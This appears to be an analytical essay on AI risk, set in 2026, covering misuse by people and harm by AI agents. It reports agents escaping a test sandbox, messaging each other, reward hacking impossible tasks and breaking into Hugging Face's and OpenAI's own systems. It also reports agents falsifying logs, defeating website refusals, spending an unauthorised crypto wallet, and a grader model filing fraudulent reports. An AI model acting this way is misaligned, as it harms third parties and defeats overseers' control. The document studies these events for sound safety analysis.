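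The more successful parts of these campaigns relied on old methods, namely a respectable-looking organisation, forged documents and articles in existing publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case from August, when the company banned Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community". OpenAI also observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such groups typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

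Anthropic likewise found operators who produced a lot of material but showed little sign of reaching an audience. One operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 300 false news stories and 1,500 headlines, but Anthropic saw no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, and Anthropic found no sign that its material had spread into real communities. People who worked for Russian state media had less trouble reaching an audience, because their employers already had readers and viewers.

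Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that foreign trolls "aren't geniuses" and "only get a foothold if we give them one", the Gibraltar Chronicle reported in *MI5 chief says ‘true whole-of-society effort’ needed to counter terror threats*. He also said that AI can tailor radicalising material to an individual. If future models become much better at changing people's minds in long private conversations, greater capability may help propagandists more than it does now. The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed are poor evidence on this, because neither company could measure whether anyone changed their mind.

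### Cyberattacks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

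A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked some of the same organisations without AI. AI probably helped mainly by letting the same number of people pursue more targets, which raises N in the formula N × p × D × s. It is unclear whether p rose as well, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without AI.

Less skilled attackers may gain more. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, had adopted this way of working. One criminal used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage group used agents to keep security products from detecting its malware, which raises s, the share of attacks that defences fail to stop. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had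 banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what is typical. The company also could not observe the same criminals working without AI. The cases show that people with modest resources can carry out serious attacks with an AI agent, but not how often such attempts succeed.

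#### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Researchers can learn more about the effect of capability by giving successive models the same task. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares how well it and Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier the same year, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

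Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight, and had complete, working attacks by morning. An expert might eventually have found some of the same flaws without the model, but someone without training would almost certainly have failed, so nearly all of the engineers' success was uplift.

Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to hack. They wrote that its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing software flaws. If so, it is hard to slow only the dangerous part of progress, because a developer who makes a model better at programming will tend to make it better at hacking too.

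Outside tests support much of this account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

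Three successes in ten attempts would be enough for a patient attacker who could easily retry, since the attacker would need only one. However, the simulated network had no people or programs defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals, schools and small businesses probably have networks closer to the weakly defended kind.

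Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of those comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Combining about 15 tests, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

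The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had made up to $100 million of credit available for such searches, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the searches. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily tested piece of software that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools.

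In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

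Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and software developers so that they could start repairing their systems. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building attacks as one of the main reasons for this restriction. By September, Anthropic had found only one case of misuse of its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, in which someone was trying to copy a model's abilities. Attackers had done all the damage described above with weaker models.

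This evidence can support either side. It suggests that restricting the best models works for a while, but also that criminals can do a great deal without them. Both can be true if better models would make the same criminals even more dangerous, as the tests imply.

Those tests give AI only to the attacker, but defenders have it too, so the net effect on victims depends on which side benefits more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly. By April they had found thousands of possible serious flaws and were still working through the reports. Experts checked these by hand before the software's owners received them. The owners had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws. A model can find a flaw overnight, but the people responsible for the software still have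 to confirm it, write a repair and get users to install it.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack could do far more damage than almost any cyberattack, and researchers have directly measured how much AI helps people with some of the skills involved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic filters for dangerous requests switched off.

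The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, though a difference of one person could easily be chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the low success rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

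A trial would have to be very large to detect the sort of uplift in the example at the start of this section. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group. Nobody is likely to run a trial that trains 16,000 people to work with viruses. For rare and catastrophic crimes, a small trial that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

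Other results from the trial suggested more benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main test, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than no benefit.

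#### Why knowledge did not become skill

AI made a much larger difference to biology work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants and used models from 2025.

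The two studies are compatible if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skill. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Handling a delicate instrument is easier to learn from a video than from a written explanation. The participants also had trouble using AI effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models often scored higher on their own than when a novice used them.

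Greater model capability alone will not remove some of these limits, but it might remove others. On one laboratory task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice. A more accurate model would have given them a better start. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Their trial also left out some difficulties that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results could instead overstate what an attacker could do with a model's help.

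#### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic uses capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons concerns help with weapons that people already know how to make, and the higher concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for these thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

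These judgements are partly decisions about how much uncertainty to accept. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. It no longer had the evidence to say this about its current models, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. It had not measured how much Claude changes an expert's chance of building a weapon. Hong's trial does not contradict this caution, since it tested novices with models from the year before.

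The same report gives an example of how capability matters. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Safeguards blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. By Anthropic's own estimate, the uplift was limited and substantially smaller than its more capable models would have provided. The company did not accuse the researcher of intending any harm. By contrast, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the newer Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

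#### The warning from MI5

In his speech on 13 October 2026, McCallum said that AI's potential to change the danger from biological weapons was "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that he also said this danger had not yet been realised. He worried that AI could give dangerous knowledge to people with little skill if safeguards failed, and that it could create entirely new pathogens. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate "the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

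McCallum published no estimate of uplift, so his warning adds little to what scientists know about AI models. It is more useful as evidence about terrorists' intentions, which MI5 is well placed to judge. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for about 25 years but had found them hard to get. If he is right, some people would probably use any uplift AI gave them, and their lack of skill has been an important protection.

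AI can be a serious danger even if it gives malicious people only a small uplift on average. Suppose that ten groups a year try to cause an epidemic, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and that an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If AI triples each group's chance, the expected harm rises by $2 billion a year, even though all ten groups will almost certainly still fail in any given year. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation shows only that the risk could be large even if there have been no attacks and a trial has found no significant effect.

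### When misuse is a reason to worry about capability

Even if misuse is the main risk, growing capability may still be a reason to worry, depending on the kind of misuse. People who say that misuse is the main risk often assume that it isn't.

| Kind of misuse | What AI mainly changes | What still limits the offender | Likely gain from more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Number of attempts | Live contact, banks' checks | Small to moderate |
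| Crude sexual deepfakes | Number of offenders | Very little | Small |
| Influence campaigns | Amount of material | Finding an audience | Small so far |
| Cyberattacks | Attempts, chance of success and ability to avoid detection | Well-defended networks | Large |
| Biological weapons | Knowledge, and perhaps the chance of success | Manual skill, materials, facilities | Uncertain, possibly very large |

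The argument against a slowdown is sound for crude deepfakes. Offenders already have the tools they need, so delaying the next frontier model would spare few victims. Much the same is true of mass-produced propaganda and frauds that need only a fluent chatbot.

The argument fails for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview could do things its predecessor almost never could, and people without training could use it to do them. Anyone who thinks hackers are the main danger therefore has a reason to care how quickly models improve and how soon open-weight models catch up. Gates reached much the same conclusion when he linked the danger from criminals to the latest models.

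Biology is harder to judge because the best trial, which found no significant uplift from the models of mid-2025, could easily have missed one, and models have improved a great deal since. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that AI already supplies much of the knowledge a novice lacks. If the main remaining obstacle is manual skill, better models might add little until they can also coach someone through the work or direct machines that do it, but each improvement could matter sooner if the obstacle is errors in the models' advice.

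A slowdown may therefore do most to limit a harm that is not the largest today. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud costs $900 million a year and AI-assisted hacking costs $300 million. If the next generation of models raised fraud losses by 5% and tripled hacking losses, annual losses would grow by $45 million from fraud and $600 million from hacking. Hacking would then account for 93% of the increase that a slowdown could delay.

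## Harm by AI systems that nobody ordered

Nobody intended the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas fraudsters, propagandists and hackers intend the harm they do with AI. The break-in did little economic damage, but it is the main counterexample to the claim that serious harm from AI comes only from people.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

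OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

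The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to pass without solving it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they acted on the assumption that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

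Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

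Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to act.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both |
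| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' messages | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed an internal service and gained administrator access to it | OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Agents were behaving suspiciously inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

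The Indian Express carried a New York Times report that the agents had hacked systems for two months "without anyone realizing" what they were doing. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, staff saw parts of the activity and did not understand what they meant. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the significance of the messages in early July.

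### Reward hacking

OpenAI blames the break-in on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. It also found that the way it had trained the models contributed.

Developers train a model partly by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. Training then makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Reward hacking is earning a score in a way the designers did not want. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points.

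A little arithmetic shows why impossible tasks encourage it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point. Let a be the chance that an honest attempt produces it, c the chance that a cheat produces it, and m the chance that the grader misses the cheat. If a cheat that the grader catches earns nothing, cheating pays better than honesty on average when

c × m > a

Suppose, for illustration, that a passing answer earns one point, a cheat works half the time, and the grader misses half of the cheats that work. Cheating then earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that can solve the task honestly 60% of the time does better by being honest. On an impossible task, honest effort earns nothing, so any cheat that occasionally works and escapes notice earns more.

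Penalties help if the grader is good at catching cheats. But if a pass earns one point and the grader misses nine successful cheats in ten, cheating on an impossible task raises the model's expected score unless the penalty for each caught cheat is at least nine points. A more capable model is also likely to find a working cheat more often, because it can spot weaknesses that a weaker model would overlook. It may also hide the cheat better, so the grader misses more of them.

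OpenAI found examples of this in its training records. In one, an agent had to recreate software without access to the original. It gained access anyway, copied the original exactly and received full credit. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the break-in. During one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe parts of their environment unrelated to the task.

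Yoshua Bengio gave the same explanation in an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). He wrote that a scoring program that does not detect cheating still rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time. Developers cannot simply penalize every shortcut, because they often want an agent to find unexpected efficiencies.

### Medicare and other cases

About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. On 18 June, during an internal test, the agent searched a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, for figures on public spending on medicine. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got round the refusals and opened files that were not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent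 saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened, by emailing a public mailbox. The company said it had needed the last month to investigate and check the facts, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's systems had not detected the breach.

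Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, and it was minor by the standards of Australian data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several larger ones, including a cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure that exposed personal and health information about 12.9 million people. But the Medicare case is in one way more worrying than the break-in at Hugging Face. The Medicare agent had a routine research question, so a hacking test cannot explain why it started hacking.

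By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. Forlini describes one in which an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

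Other companies besides OpenAI have had such cases. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, Sabin reported. METR had already catalogued 44 incidents, for a report it published in May, in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent knowingly exceeded its task and acted to conceal it, and in five its deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records. METR concluded that routine monitoring, if it had been in use, could have caught all 44 cases.

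#### Why the cases give no rate

These cases are not a random sample, and as with the record of invented court citations, there is no count of the times when nothing went wrong.

METR took 18 of the incidents in its catalogue from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on its models. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse than others, since a company that publishes more detail will have more cases in the catalogue.

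OpenAI's list has similar problems. The company discloses cases whether or not they caused harm, and none of the first six it published under its new reporting rules had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI said those reports were not a full account and should not be used as evidence of how common misalignment is. Many of the 19 cases date from May and June, but that could partly reflect which records OpenAI searched after the break-in.

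Some cases became public only because outsiders found them. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said it had not considered the takeover a security incident, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events.

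The published cases may therefore be a small part of the total, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones. The published cases show that agents from several companies have knowingly gone beyond their tasks, sometimes while doing ordinary work, but they do not show whether this is becoming more common as models improve.

### Three readings of the break-in

Someone who thinks present AI is weak could describe the Hugging Face break-in as an unreliable system cheating on a test, and a good deal of what happened supports that description. The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and attacked a company for information they did not need. They also sometimes coordinated badly. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied.

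Newport and others blame careless engineering. OpenAI included impossible tasks in the test, missed or misjudged several warnings and restarted its experiments two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the New York Times that AI companies often ignore safety practices that other industries established long ago.

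OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. How much this protects people depends on how many agents are running. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agents in 100 attack outside systems under test conditions and two in 10,000 do so in normal use. If ten million agents in normal use worked on similarly difficult tasks, 2,000 of them would still attack outside systems.

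Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. Agents that kept to their task would have done no harm in the same badly secured environment.

The third reading is that capable agents were pursuing an aim nobody wanted them to have. An aim here means a result that an agent's actions consistently work towards, whether or not the agent has feelings. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. By Shah and colleagues' distinction, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents had registered that they were doing something wrong and did it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as "misaligned with the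 goals of their assigned tasks".

Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help the others cheat, so they were not simply trying to get a high score for themselves. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and it thinks this training carried over to situations where nobody had asked them to cooperate. If so, the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had rewarded combined to produce behaviour it did not want.

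#### How an old flaw becomes more dangerous

The first and third readings are compatible, because the agents were both unreliable at keeping to the rules and highly capable at breaking into computers. OpenAI was already writing about reward hacking a decade ago. Cheating does no harm when a program can only steer a boat, but a program that can discover unknown flaws in software may cheat by breaking into another company.

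A more capable model can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often, because each failure can be more harmful. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to harmful cheating and each case costs $100 to fix. Over a million tasks, the damage comes to $100,000. If a better model cheats half as often, but each case costs $10,000 because the model can reach more systems, the damage over a million tasks comes to $5 million.

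This is a problem for the argument that AI is too unreliable to be a major threat by itself, which depends on unreliability making a system less dangerous. It does when the system fails at the harmful act, but at Hugging Face the system failed at its task by doing something harmful, and it did that rather well.

The careless-engineering reading can also be true. In the formula N × p × D × s, impossible tasks raised p, the chance that an agent would do something harmful. Poor containment raised s, the share of attempts that defences failed to stop, and the agents' skill raised D. Better engineering might well have prevented this break-in, but OpenAI would still have had a model that tended to attack other people's systems when it got stuck.

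The cases that METR and OpenAI describe show that AI systems can cause harm that nobody wanted, but the known damage in each case was far smaller than the damage from ordinary crime. Most serious harm may still come from people who want to cause it.

### How far away loss of control is

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", as Avcioglu (2026) reported, and slowed some of its research afterwards. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected extremely rapid advances over the following six months and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Six weeks later, Gates said the big impact of AI getting out of control was still years away.

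METR's own assessment from May is more cautious than Cotra's. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" early in the year, in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not have made it very hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

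The events of July fit the first half of this assessment better than the second. Over 1,000 agents organised themselves for several days without OpenAI's permission, but they made no serious effort to survive. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. When one agent's stolen password stopped working, it simply posted a notice about it for the other agents.

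Clearing up afterwards was harder. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had apparently not planned for this. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. Agents that are only trying to pass a test are much easier to shut down than agents trying to stay in control.

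Cotra's "50%" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Its meaning depends on what the other half is. If agents mainly lack skill, a takeover could be close, because on the trend METR reported in November, the length of task that models can complete roughly triples every six months. Amodei's forecast of a huge botnet requires only this kind of progress, with no change in agents' goals. But a takeover would also require agents to keep pursuing power when people resisted them, and nobody knows whether or when training will produce that behavior.

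Gates's "years away" has the same weakness, because he didn't explain what agents still lack or how long they will take to acquire it. The break-in makes such confidence harder to justify, since agents did dangerous things for days before OpenAI understood what was happening. But it doesn't justify Cotra's estimate either, because the agents showed no sign of trying to control anything beyond their test.

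### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt into its offices for six days in total. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and let them interview nine of its researchers. They took no payment from the company. The three say they understood the incident substantially better each time they went back, and Cotra told the New York Times that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves.

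The investigators could not read all the records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' account of events. They saw no sign that it was lying to them but were not confident that they would have caught it. Around 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors.

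The limits on the investigation's scope matter more than these difficulties. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them largely to one week in July, which excluded the training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the break-in is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

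Independent investigators also depend on companies' goodwill. Companies could withdraw from METR's May report at any point without METR disclosing it. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to its assessment, partly because it needs to stay on good terms with the companies.

OpenAI excluded from the July investigation the three questions whose answers would do most to settle which reading is right: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has published its own answer to the second, but the investigators did not check it. METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.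 In August, outsiders could not even query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

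## What a slowdown would change for each kind of risk

People use the word "slowdown" for several measures that stop different activities, and most of these measures stop less than the word suggests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training for a little over two weeks. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model, and Amodei asked for a law that would make every frontier company wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Sanders and Casar want Congress to go much further.

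### What each measure stops

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customers' products all continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real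 competitive cost", it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Anthropic has moved the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei presents this as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company will extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress on safety by January. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

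The other step is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. The company can start safety and security work with the model as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei said the 14-day period may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

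The law Amodei wants would work the same way but impose a longer wait. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, no company could use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would again be exempt. The wait alone would not stop a company from selling the new model or from using its older models to help train the next one.

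Such a law would have to define "significantly greater" and say when the clock starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact parameters, with an auditor. They could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, though someone would still have to define "substantially". A developer who wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty.

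Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has proposed no values for the thresholds. This power could have no effect or stop the leading companies for years, depending on where an agency set the thresholds.

The Sanders and Casar bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. The article's headline says the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, the bill is the only one of these measures that could force companies to withdraw models people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress.

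### Why a wait delays less than a halt

On METR's November estimate, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A complete halt of t months therefore forgoes growth by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

The table gives the result for halts of several lengths. The last column uses METR's slower long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, in case the recent pace does not last.

| Length of a complete halt | Growth forgone at the recent pace | Growth forgone on the long-run trend |
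|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

A 90-day halt would keep the best public model's task horizon at 27 hours, instead of the roughly 48 hours it would have reached at the recent pace. Harm need not rise in proportion to the length of task a model can complete, so the halt would not necessarily make harm 1.8 times lower.

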